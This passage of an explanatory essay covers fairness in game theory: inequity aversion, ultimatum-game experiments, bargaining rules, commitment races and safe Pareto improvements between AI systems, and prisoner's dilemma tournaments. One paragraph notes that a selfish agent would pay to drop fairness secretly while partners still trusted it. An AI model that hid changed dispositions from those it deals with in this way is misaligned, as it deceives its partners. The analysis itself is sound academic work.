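Counting apples avoids this problem, since six each is an equal split whatever their utilities are. Fehr and Schmidt's formula avoids it too, because it compares amounts of money. Rabin's model measures Ann's kindness to Bob as a fraction of the range of payoffs she could give him, so doubling all his payoffs leaves it unchanged. A selfish agent with a policy of fairness only needs to know how Bob will respond, and rescaling doesn't affect that either. So the rules that fail this test are mainly those that compare raw utilities, whatever the agent's reason for following them. A separate aim of "equal benefit" also fails until someone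 specifies what to measure.

People dividing a shared resource may still disagree about how to measure a fair share. In an experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser, which Fehr and Schmidt describe, players bargained over 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. Splitting the chips equally gave the proposer three times as much money, while splitting the money equally meant giving the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal amounts of money much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value.

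### Selling one's concern for fairness

Suppose someone offers to pay Ann to let them remove her concern for fairness. With people this is a thought experiment, but a designer can do this to an artificial agent by editing its program.

If Ann has a beta of 0.6 and is about to divide 10 dollars with Bob, who can't refuse, she plans to give him half and has a utility of 5. After the change she would keep everything. She has to judge the offer by her present utility function, which values keeping 10 dollars plus a payment *m* at:

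(10 + *m*) − 0.6 × (10 + *m*) = 0.4 × (10 + *m*)

This is more than 5 only if *m* is above 2.50, so she turns down 2 dollars and accepts 3.

That calculation assumes that Ann objects to the inequality itself. If she objects only to feeling bad about it, she would even pay for the change, because it would remove the feeling. The formula doesn't distinguish the two kinds of people, because they make the same choices until someone offers them such a change.

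A selfish agent will give up being fair if the payment is worth more than the cooperation it will lose. In the earlier example with equal numbers of constrained and straightforward maximisers, being constrained was worth about 0.03 per meeting. With 100 meetings left, the agent would want a payment of more than 3.3. Before its last meeting, a tiny payment would be enough. If it could change secretly, so that partners still took it for a constrained maximiser, it would itself pay to change. Secrecy gives an agent that dislikes inequality no such reason to change, and this is the clearest difference between fairness as a policy and fairness as a preference.

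It is less clear what an agent with a separate aim would do. In the 2018 posts, fairness mostly settles what preferences leave open, but Ann prefers the payment, so her preferences already settle this choice. She sells her fairness for a cent unless she expects to lose by the change later. If her aim can override her preferences, she might refuse any price, but only if the aim also forbids her to abandon it. A rule of equal shares doesn't obviously forbid that. Her designer would have to add the prohibition, or she would be in much the same position as Armstrong's satisficer, which has no reason not to become a maximiser.

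### The same offer with different alternatives

*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports an experiment in which the proposer had at most two ways to divide a sum. One was always 8/2, meaning 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other was 5/5, 2/8 or 10/0, depending on the game, and in a fourth game 8/2 was the only option. In every game, the responder got 2 by accepting 8/2 and nothing by rejecting it. According to Fehr and Schmidt, 45% of responders rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5, but only 9% did when it was 10/0.

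Güney and Newell repeated the experiment with 50 psychology students, who decided in advance which offers to accept. The students believed that other students were making the offers, though a computer generated them. *There's Something about a Fair Split* reports another version. Responders rejected 8/2 at similar rates in the two studies.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Güney and Newell | *There's Something about a Fair Split* |
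|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60% | 47% |
| 2/8 | 42% | 39% |
| 10/0 | 18% | 19% |
| No alternative | 14% | 22% |

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain this. It gives accepting 8/2 a utility of 2 − 6*α*, so a responder rejects it if her *α* is above one third, whatever else the proposer could have done. Falk and colleagues conclude that no model based only on the final division of money can fully capture such behaviour. Results from twelve games of this kind in *Reciprocity models revisited* support the same conclusion. The formula could fit the data if *α* changed with the alternatives, but it would then no longer be a theory about outcomes alone.

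Rabin's model does better. If the proposer expects the responder to accept, the kindness of choosing 8/2 over 5/5 is (2 − 3.5)/3 = −½, and the kindness of choosing it over 10/0 is (2 − 1)/2 = ½. This explains the largest difference in rejection rates. But the kindness of choosing 8/2 over 2/8 is also −½, although people rejected 8/2 less often then than when the alternative was 5/5. And since a proposer with no choice has a kindness of zero, nobody should reject 8/2 from such a proposer, yet 14% and 22% did.

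The economist David Levine's 1998 model also explains the result with a utility function. His agents want to help generous people and harm spiteful ones. An 8/2 split is evidence of spite if the player could have chosen 5/5, but not if the player had no choice. Ordinary game theory can handle this because the agent's utility depends on what kind of person the other player is, not on what that player intended.

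Responders seem to care about both outcomes and conduct. The same three economists ran a version in which rejecting an offer cost each player 2 units instead of everything. Rejecting 8/2 then left the players with 6 and 0, the same gap as accepting, so a dislike of inequality gave no reason to reject. The rejection rate fell from 56% to 19%. Fehr and Schmidt infer that about a third of the original rejections fit a pure wish to punish. The true share may be higher, because giving up 2 units in this version took only 2 from the proposer, instead of 8.

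Some responders apparently compare an offer with what they might have got, even when nobody is to blame for it. When Güney and Newell took the choice away from the proposer but still showed responders the alternative, 37% rejected an 8/2 offer if the alternative was 5/5 and 15% if it was 10/0. In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, the average rejection rate was 33.2% when a person chose the offer and 30.5% when a computer did.

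Responses to kind acts give weaker evidence for reciprocity. In one experiment in Fehr and Schmidt's survey, people gave at least as much reward to a player who had no chance to show kindness as to one who was free to help them. In another, however, two thirds of people responded kindly when the other player had chosen to be kind, compared with one third when the kindness was forced.

People refused 8/2 less often when the alternative was 2/8 than when it was 5/5. Gauthier's policy fits this better than a selfish policy does, since 2/8 is no fairer than 8/2. A selfish policy can explain part of the pattern. If proposers can foresee refusals, a selfish responder should refuse 8/2 whenever that would lead the proposer to make a better offer. She should therefore refuse when the alternative is 5/5, but she has even more reason to refuse when it is 2/8, which would give her 8.

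These games were anonymous and played once, so a policy could only have worked as a habit. Güney and Newell therefore had another group play repeatedly and build reputations. If people had been rejecting offers because they mistakenly felt their reputation was at stake, a real reputation should have made them reject more. When the alternative was 5/5, this group rejected 8/2 offers 52% of the time, compared with 60% in the first experiment. The rejection rate rose sharply only when the proposer had no choice, from 14% to 49%. This counts against reputation as the main reason for refusing unfair offers, though the two experiments used different people.

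### Which predictions follow from each view

In the table, F marks a prediction that follows from the view, and D marks one that depends on how someone fills it in.

| View | Secret division | Rescaling Bob's utilities | Payment to drop fairness | 8/2 with different alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for equal payoffs (Fehr and Schmidt) | D: gives half if beta is above 0.5 | F: no change | D: price depends on beta and on whether the agent minds inequality or the feeling | F: same response each time |
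| Preference for repaying kindness (Rabin) | F: keeps everything | F: no change | D: price depends on future dealings | F: response varies |
| Selfish policy | F: keeps everything | F: no change | F: sells if the payment exceeds the lost cooperation | D: varies if others can foresee refusals |
| Separate aim | D: on whom the rule covers | D: on what the rule measures | D: on whether the rule protects itself | D: on whether the rule judges shares or conduct |

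The separate-aim view has a D in every column because its prediction depends on which rule the agent follows. An agent that refuses every unfairly small share would reject 8/2 in all four games, while one that objects to unfair conduct would accept it from a proposer who had no choice. Until people who hold this view choose a rule, it can fit any result, and Shah's function has the same fault.

Economists face the same danger when they add terms to a utility function to fit new evidence. In Charness and Rabin's model, the worse a player has behaved, the less that player counts in the others' utility. Fehr and Schmidt think the model has so many free parameters that it would be very hard to test.

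The dispute is verbal only if a utility function can contain anything. A function of material payoffs alone makes predictions, and the experiments with 8/2 offers contradict them. Once someone states a fairness rule precisely, an economist can usually write a richer function that produces the same choices. The exception is an agent so strict about its rule that it violates the continuity axiom, like the person who wouldn't risk breaking a promise for any gain.

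## Bargaining between agents that disagree about what is fair

Two agents that both want to play fair get no deal if each insists on its own fair point, the division it considers fair. If one gives way, the other can exploit it by taking more than the first considers fair and leaving it with less. Several policies are meant to let agents keep some of the gains from a deal without rewarding those that exaggerate what they deserve.

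### Choosing a fair point

Suppose Ann and Bob can divide 10 dollars, but they get nothing if they don't agree on a split. Each cares only about their own money, and Bob's employer forbids him to take more than 6 dollars.

John Nash's 1950 solution picks the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains, where a gain is how much more a player gets than it would without a deal. If Bob gets *b* dollars, the product is *b* × (10 − *b*), which is largest when *b* is 5. Ann and Bob therefore get 5 dollars each, and the limit on Bob makes no difference.

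In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each player the same fraction of the most it could gain. Ann could gain at most 10 dollars and Bob 6, so she gets 6.25 and he gets 3.75, which is 62.5% of the maximum for each. With two players, this is the same as Gauthier's rule of equal relative concessions.

Both solutions are Pareto optimal, and neither changes if we rescale a player's utilities. They differ because Nash assumed that removing options the players wouldn't have chosen shouldn't affect the result. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this assumption with the requirement that Bob never lose from new options that raise the most he could get at every payoff for Ann, which Nash's solution doesn't guarantee. Bob could reasonably say that a limit of 6 dollars is irrelevant when he is only asking for 5. Ann could just as reasonably say that with an equal split she loses half of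 what she might have had, while he loses only a sixth.

Both solutions also depend on what happens without a deal. If Bob could get 2 dollars elsewhere, Nash's solution would give him 6 dollars, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would give him about 4.67. A player therefore gains by improving its own fallback, and can also gain by worsening the other side's.

Selfish players can sometimes reach a definite split without any idea of fairness. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, covers Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which players take turns making offers and money loses value with each round of delay. Suppose two players are splitting 10 dollars and each round of delay reduces the money's value by 10%. Whoever makes the offer keeps *x* dollars and gives the other player just enough to stop her from refusing and making the next offer herself. So 10 − *x* = 0.9*x*, and *x* is 5.26.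 If the loss per round is only 1%, *x* is 5.03, and as the loss approaches zero, the split approaches Nash's solution.

In this model, though, a player gets more by being more patient. If delay costs Bob 10% a round and Ann only 5%, she keeps about 6.90 dollars when she makes the first offer. Bob may not think her patience entitles her to more. The result also assumes that neither player can commit to a demand in advance.

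### Accepting less only if the other side gets less

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what an agent should do when the other side has a different fair point. He takes the fair point itself as given, and calls the method for finding it "magical" because utilities have no common scale.

In his example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's programs, so they can reach binding agreements. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

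| Outcome | Agent's payoff | Other side's payoff | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 12 | 12 | Accepts as fair |
| The other side defects once | 9 | 14 | Refuses |
| A compromise | 10 | 11 | Accepts |
| No deal: both always defect | 8 | 8 | |

If the agent refuses (9, 14), it gets 8 instead of 9. But if it would accept this bargain, anyone who had read its program would offer it nothing better.

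If the other side sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair, the agent shouldn't accept that either, because it would be rewarding others for having self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can accept (10, 11), because the other side then gets less than the 12 it would get at the agent's fair point. The other side can accept too, because the agent gets only 10, less than the 11 the other side considers fair. Neither has exploited the other, and both do better than with no deal. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent accepts less than its fair point gives it only if the other side also gets less than that point gives it.

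To find such a compromise, each agent prepares a list of outcomes that starts at its fair point and gets worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). The agents then look for an outcome that both lists allow. Yudkowsky suggests ending the list well before the no-deal outcome, so that an agent with a very skewed idea of fairness gets nothing extra.

Suppose Ann thinks that she and Bob should get 5 dollars each, while Bob thinks that he should get 6 and she should get 4. They can throw money away if necessary. For every dollar by which Ann falls short of 5, she requires Bob to get 20 cents less than 5. Bob applies the same penalty, starting from his own fair point. If Ann gets *a* and Bob gets *b*, the best outcome that both accept satisfies:

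*b* = 5 − 0.2 × (5 − *a*)

*a* = 4 − 0.2 × (6 − *b*)

In the solution, Ann gets 3.75 dollars, Bob gets 4.75, and they waste 1.50. The table shows the results for other penalties and what Bob would get if he claimed 7 dollars instead of 6.

| Penalty per dollar | Ann gets | Bob gets | Wasted | Bob gets if he claims 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 cents | 3.75 | 4.75 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
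| 50 cents | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Stuart Armstrong proposed the version without a penalty in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. In it, each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Both sides do better than they would with any penalty, and neither can raise its own payoff by exaggerating, because its claims affect only what the other side gets.

Another commenter objected that Bob also loses nothing by exaggerating. If he claims 7 dollars, he still gets 5, but Ann's share falls from 4 to 3. The commenter described "pirates", agents that choose whatever is worst for the other side when they have nothing at stake themselves. Even a tiny penalty for exaggerating would keep pirates honest, and it would also deter an agent that slightly prefers to hurt others. Without a penalty, Bob could also threaten to lower his estimate of Ann's fair share unless she raises her estimate of his. Armstrong replied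 that every system is open to that kind of threat.

Yudkowsky worried about agents that accept unfair deals. Claiming 6 dollars instead of 5 costs Bob 25 cents against someone like Ann when the penalty is 20 cents, but gains him a dollar against a pushover. So the claim pays if more than a fifth of the agents he might meet are pushovers. With a penalty of 50 cents, it pays only if more than half of them are. With no penalty, it pays if there is any chance of meeting one. Harsher penalties therefore discourage false claims but make sincere disagreements more expensive.

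An agent setting the penalty also has to consider the other side's alternatives. Suppose a seller responds to a buyer's unfairly low price by selling him only half as many paperclips. If the buyer can get the other half from another seller at the same price, he has lost nothing.

### Garrabrant's general form

Scott Garrabrant generalised this rule in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and the players choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's set.

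The sets might not overlap at all, so Garrabrant restricts them. Whatever the others do, a player must have at least one response that keeps it from being exploited, and these responses must not jump when the others change their behaviour slightly. Garrabrant proved that the sets then share at least one Pareto optimal outcome.

He illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. If Ann cooperates with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 2*q* − *p* and his is 2*p* − *q*. Full cooperation gives them 1 each. If each objects only to getting less than the other, the overlap is the set of outcomes where *p* equals *q*, and the best of these is full cooperation.

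Now suppose each thinks that they themselves should cooperate 90% of the time and the other always. Ann's fair point gives her 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and Bob 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, and his gives them the reverse. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. Ann therefore accepts an outcome only if:

Bob's payoff ≤ 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − Ann's payoff)

Bob has the same condition with the names swapped. In the best outcome that meets both conditions, they have the same payoff *u*, so *u* = 0.69 + 0.1*u*, which gives *u* = 23/30, or about 0.77. Both players cooperate with probability 23/30. Each gets about 23% less than full cooperation would have given them, after wanting 10% more.

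Garrabrant's procedure protects only agents that object to being exploited. In another of his examples, Ann objects to getting less than Bob, while Bob considers any outcome fair as long as he cooperates. The overlap then includes every outcome in which Bob cooperates. These range from 1 for each agent to 2 for Ann and −1 for Bob. All are Pareto optimal, and the procedure doesn't determine which to choose.

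### Accepting unfair offers at random

In the ultimatum game, the responder can't propose a compromise. Yudkowsky later described a policy for this case in a novel, where children divide 12 sweets. If the responder thinks 6:6 is fair and the proposer offers 7:5, keeping 7 for himself, she accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, so he would have done better to offer 6:6. She accepts 8:4 with a probability a little further below 6/8.

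Suppose she lowers the probability by one percentage point for the first extra sweet he keeps, two for the second, and so on.

| Proposer : responder | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 7:5 | 84.7% | 5.93 | 4.24 |
| 8:4 | 73% | 5.84 | 2.92 |
| 9:3 | 63.7% | 5.73 | 1.91 |
| 10:2 | 56% | 5.60 | 1.12 |

The responder rejects unfair offers only often enough that the more the proposer asks for, the less he gets on average. The passage from the novel, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* adapts to a split of 10 dollars, explains that this policy "isn't about retaliation", since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

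If the proposer sincerely believes that 7:5 is fair, the two lose 1.83 sweets between them on average. If the responder always refused anything below 6, they would lose all 12. The proposer can use the same policy in reverse. If the responder insists on 6 sweets and he thinks she deserves 5, he can offer her 6 with a probability just under 5/6, and otherwise make an offer that she will reject.

Sincere disagreements waste more when both sides ask for a lot. Suppose Ann and Bob each think they deserve 60 dollars out of 100, and Bob proposes 60 for himself. Ann thinks he deserves 40, so she accepts with a probability just under 40/60, or two thirds. He gets about 40 dollars on average, but she gets only about 26.67. With a single offer from Bob, she can't reduce his average without reducing her own. Armstrong's rule would give each of them 40 on average. They could throw away 20 dollars and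 split the rest equally, or agree to an 80% chance of splitting the full 100 equally and a 20% chance of getting nothing.

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that a proposer who cares about his average winnings has just as much reason to offer half if the responder simply refuses anything less. Random acceptance might also tempt an optimistic proposer to ask for more than half. Against the responder in the table, asking for 7 sweets raises his average winnings if he thinks there is more than a 6.5% chance that she is really a pushover. Against a responder who always refuses less than 6, it does so only if he thinks that chance is above 6/7, or about 86%. Random acceptance is therefore best suited to a world where most disagreements are honest.

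The proposer also has to believe that the responder will follow the policy even when she would get more money by accepting. According to *Ultimatum game*, a page on how different decision theories handle the game, an evidential decision theorist would accept 1 dollar. A follower of functional decision theory can refuse for the same reason she would pay the driver in Parfit's desert case, if the proposer could have predicted her response.

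Checking that a refusal was random may also be hard. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author told a manager that an average performance rating would mean a 90% chance of staying in the job. After getting an average rating, the author rolled a ten-sided die without the manager seeing, and stayed.

### When the proposer can try again

Random acceptance can fail if a rejected proposer gets another chance. Suppose the responder accepts a 9:1 split of 10 dollars with probability 1/2, below the 5/9 the policy allows. If she rejects it, the proposer offers 5:5 and she accepts. He gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 dollars on average, and she gets 3.

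Refusing all later offers below half doesn't help her, because his second offer is exactly half. She could make his opening offer unprofitable by punishing him afterwards, but she would then have to accept the equal split no more than 20% of the time. It wastes less to reject every unfair offer until the proposer makes a final one, and accept at random only then.

The responder then needs to know which offer is final. A proposer might come back with a better offer because his alternative fell through or because he learned that the goods were worth more than he had thought. A responder who never reopens negotiations misses these deals, while one who always does gives proposers a reason to start low. If she can't tell an honest change of mind from a tactic, she has to put up with some missed deals and some low first offers.

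### Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

LessWrong users often recommend both refusing unfair offers and never giving in to threats. In July 2026, participants in a forum discussion there asked whether this advice is consistent. Ann might announce that she will reject any offer below 5 dollars, even though she doesn't want to carry this out and benefits only if Bob gives in. Her announcement looks like a threat, so by the same advice Bob should ignore it.

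One possible answer is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the two had never met. A mugger's victim is worse off than if they had never met, but Bob is no worse off when Ann refuses, because he would have had nothing without her either. However, it isn't always clear what the baseline should be, and one participant doubted that anyone has a solid formal account of it.

Another test is whether carrying out the warning would be in the speaker's interest anyway. A lender that repossesses a house when the borrower stops paying is recovering its money, so its warning isn't a threat. By this test, Ann's policy is a threat if she cares only about money, because refusing 4 dollars costs her 4 dollars.

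Some participants appealed to fairness, arguing that insisting on 5 dollars is legitimate but insisting on 9 is a threat, because it demands more than a fair share. This fits how most people talk, but it can't settle a dispute between agents who disagree about what is fair. If Bob thinks a 6:4 split is fair, he will see Ann's refusal of 4 dollars as a threat meant to get her an extra dollar.

Bob can respond to a demand at random instead of deciding whether it is a threat. Suppose he thinks a 5:5 split is fair, and Ann has committed to rejecting anything below 8 dollars. If he offers her 8 with a probability just under 5/8, she expects slightly less than 5, so she gains nothing from the commitment. He gets about 1.25 dollars on average, whereas he would get nothing if he always refused her demand.

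The same method works in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other. Suppose a driver who keeps going gets 5 if the other swerves, the one who swerves gets −1, and each gets −100 in a crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2. If Bob commits to driving straight on, Ann can swerve with a probability of 97%, which brings his average below 2. But her own average is then about −4, compared with −1 if she always swerved. If drivers would always commit to driving straight on against someone who always swerves, Ann's policy is better for her only if it deters at least about half of them.

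### Threats and the ROSE value

Some bargaining solutions reward threats even when nobody carries them out. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor, criticises the CoCo value for this. The CoCo value is a solution for games in which players can pay each other. It starts from a hypothetical fight in which each player tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. The players then choose whatever produces the most money in total and split the gain over the fight's outcome equally. If Ann invents a weapon that costs her nothing to use and that Bob would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, she can demand 500 dollars for not using it.

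Suppose only Bob can act, though Ann can pay him. His selfish action gives him 4 dollars and Ann nothing, while his helpful action gives him 2 and Ann 8. In the imagined fight he takes the selfish action. The helpful action produces 6 dollars more in total, and splitting this equally leaves Ann with 3 dollars and Bob with 7. If Bob could also do 10 dollars of damage to Ann at no cost to himself, the fight would leave her at −10. The helpful action would then produce 16 dollars more than the fight, so each would gain 8, leaving Bob with 12 dollars and Ann with −2.

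In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. In this example, Ann pays Bob 2 dollars, just enough to make the helpful action as good for him as the selfish one, so she ends up with 6 and he ends up with 4. The weapon makes no difference, because Bob gains nothing by using it. When both players can act, each is equally likely to lead. The leader assumes that the other will do what is best for itself, and pays the minimum needed to change its mind. The other player then proposes the best plan for the pair and keeps what is left. The ROSE value is the average of the two cases.

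Unlike the earlier rules, ROSE sets a fair point that doesn't move when one side acquires a new way to hurt the other, at least if the harm is the same whatever the victim does. Threats that punish only particular responses can still help the threatener, but its gain depends on how much it could benefit, not on how much damage it could do.

The ROSE value isn't obviously fair in other respects. A commenter gave the example of a baker who has already made a loaf and can sell it or bin it. Since the baker gets nothing from binning it, the customer needs to pay only a cent. The baker could avoid this by agreeing a price before baking, but the example shows that resisting threats and dividing gains fairly are separate problems. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE outcomes, so the players may still disagree about which one to choose.

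### Commitment races and safe Pareto improvements

Like the earlier proposal for an AI that blocks unfair deals, all these policies work best if the other side learns about them before making its demand. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* wrote that whoever commits first "effectively moves last". If Bob has already committed to offering 2 dollars out of 10 when Ann announces her policy, she can still accept at random, but she can't change his offer.

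Bob would have done better to offer half, but his commitment may not have been foolish, because he made it before he knew Ann's policy and may have had good reason to expect her to give in. Each wants the other to adapt, so he has the same kind of reason to ignore her policy as she has to ignore his commitment. If both see this, each may try to commit before the other does.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how such a race could go wrong. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before discovering that the other has too. DiGiovanni, who works at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, doubts that even advanced AI systems will necessarily agree on what is fair.

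The proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea began with unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Agents that disagree about what division is fair can still agree to make a failure to reach a deal less destructive.

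For example, two AI systems might simulate a war and honour the result. Suppose they are competing for 100 units of a resource, each is equally likely to win, and a real war would destroy 80 units. Each can expect 10 units from a real war and 50 from a simulated one in which the winner takes everything. However, a system that would have accepted 40 units to avoid a real war would now refuse them. The agreement to simulate therefore has to commit both sides to bargaining as if the war would be real.

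Another method is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than what its owner values, such as not being squirted with a water pistol. Someone who wants to extort concessions from the system then does best to threaten it with the water pistol, and nobody gets hurt if negotiations fail. The system must give in to these threats as readily as it would have given in to threats against what its owner values. Otherwise the threatener will go back to making those.

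*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can make their commitments depend on each other's programs. It gives conditions under which each agent, acting in its own interest, will agree to the same improvement, one that leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. Two agents that each demand 60 of 100 units would therefore get at least 40 each, the amount Armstrong's rule gives them.

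The conditions are demanding. The agents must commit independently, so the result doesn't yet cover an agent that announces its commitment first to influence the other. Each must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. They must also not expect an agent that rejects the improvement to bargain harder against agents that accept it. DiGiovanni's agenda also says that one of the 2024 algorithms needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify afterwards, and show that in some settings it is computationally hard even to determine whether a safe Pareto improvement exists.

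An agent may also make larger demands because it expects failure to do little harm, much as insured people may take more risks. DiGiovanni suggests that others will join only if this doesn't happen, but what they should check is unsettled. They might require an agent's demand to be the same whether or not they take part. An agent could pass this test by always demanding 60%, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that they wouldn't take part. A stricter test would also rule this out.

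Safe Pareto improvements can also bring back the original bargaining problem. If there are several ways to make conflict less harmful, and each side prefers a different one, they have to bargain over which to use.

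## Whether fair and reciprocating agents survive among maximisers

An agent that refuses unfair deals sometimes gives up money that a maximiser concerned only with its own material payoff would take. If people copy whoever earns the most, or designers discard programs that earn little, fair agents might disappear. Whether they survive among such maximisers depends mostly on how often agents meet and how well they can tell what others are like.

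### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's game. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the program with the most points overall won (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each from their match, and two that always defected would get 200.

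The winner was the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500. Tit-for-tat can't outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won by building up points in matches where both players scored well. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect.

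The second tournament had 63 programs, and their authors had seen an analysis of the first. They didn't know how long the matches would last, so they couldn't plan to defect in the final round. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod put its success down to being nice, retaliating promptly, forgiving quickly and being easy for others to understand.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats, so its win in the original tournament was likely but partly lucky. Another 31% went to a more elaborate version of tit-for-tat, which checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent is playing at random or defecting too much.

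However, it was the favourite against those opponents. *A new preprint* (2025), a post about the same project, describes a much larger tournament with every strategy the researchers could get. The best entry from the second tournament came 16th, and nearly all the strategies above it had learned to play through training. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

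The tournament format also affects which program wins. Rapoport and his co-authors took the scores from the first tournament and divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, in every possible way, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these contests, and the original runner-up won 30%, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7%. The case for not defecting first therefore looks much stronger than the case for tit-for-tat in particular.

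### Forgiving mistakes

Tit-for-tat also copes badly with errors. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. In the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. The average is the same however rare mistakes are, because each pattern lasts longer when mistakes are rarer.

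A more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, sometimes cooperates after a defection. According to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of strategies*, the documentation for a library of such programs, it does so with a fixed probability that depends on the payoffs and is one third when they are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose Bob uses this rule and Ann defects once before going back to cooperating. She first gains 2, because she gets 5 instead of 3. Two thirds of the time Bob retaliates in the next round and she gets 0 instead of 3, so her expected loss is 2. On average, she gains nothing by defecting. If Bob forgave more often, she would gain by defecting now and then.

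When two players both use the rule, a mistake leads to two more defections on average before one of them forgives. In a later tournament described in the documentation, generous tit-for-tat had the second-highest average score. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, had the third-highest.

### Extortion

A tit-for-tat player ends up with the same average payoff as their opponent, whatever the opponent does. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player can also enforce a fixed but unequal relation between the two payoffs.

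Mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round, so a player's surplus is whatever it averages above 1. Ann can make her surplus three times Bob's by remembering only the last round and cooperating with the right probability after each possible outcome.

| Last round | Ann's surplus minus 3 × Bob's | Ann's chance of cooperating next | Change in Ann's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
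| Only Ann cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column compares her chance of cooperating next with what she just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Each entry is 1/26 of the number in the second column. Over a long game, the rises and falls in her cooperation have to cancel out, because her chance of cooperating must stay between 0 and 1. The second column must therefore also average zero, so her surplus is three times Bob's, however he plays.

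| Bob's behaviour | Ann's average | Bob's average | Ann's surplus | Bob's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.91 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If Bob takes Ann's strategy as given and maximises his own score, he always cooperates. Press and Dyson simulated players who improved their own scores in small steps against an extortioner demanding five times their surplus, and all ended up cooperating fully. Ann can't raise the multiple without limit, because as it grows, her best possible average approaches 4.33 and Bob's approaches 1, which he could get by defecting. With a multiple of 1, her strategy can be tit-for-tat.

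Bob might refuse to cooperate in the hope that Ann will ask for less. Press and Dyson point out that the game is then an ultimatum game, with Ann as the proposer. But if she has fixed her strategy and will not revise it, he only hurts himself by refusing.

People withhold cooperation from extortioners, even when this lowers their own earnings. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them it was a program. Some played an extortioner, and others played a generous program designed never to average more than its partner. The extortioners earned more than the people they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. People cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortioners and 68% with generous programs. Against the stronger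 extortioner, a player who cooperated 10 percentage points less lost about 1 cent a round, while the program lost about 3.

*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite ranking and suggests that the students had too little chance to learn that cooperating would pay. Hilbe and his co-authors had already considered this explanation and argued that the generous programs were just as complicated, yet people learned to cooperate with them. I find this argument fairly convincing, though 60 rounds isn't long for working out a strategy that uses random moves.

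Extortion also has trouble spreading. When two extortioners meet, they end up defecting on each other and get a payoff of 1 each, so extortioners do worse as they become more common. Cooperative strategies can then take over.

### Players who refuse to adapt

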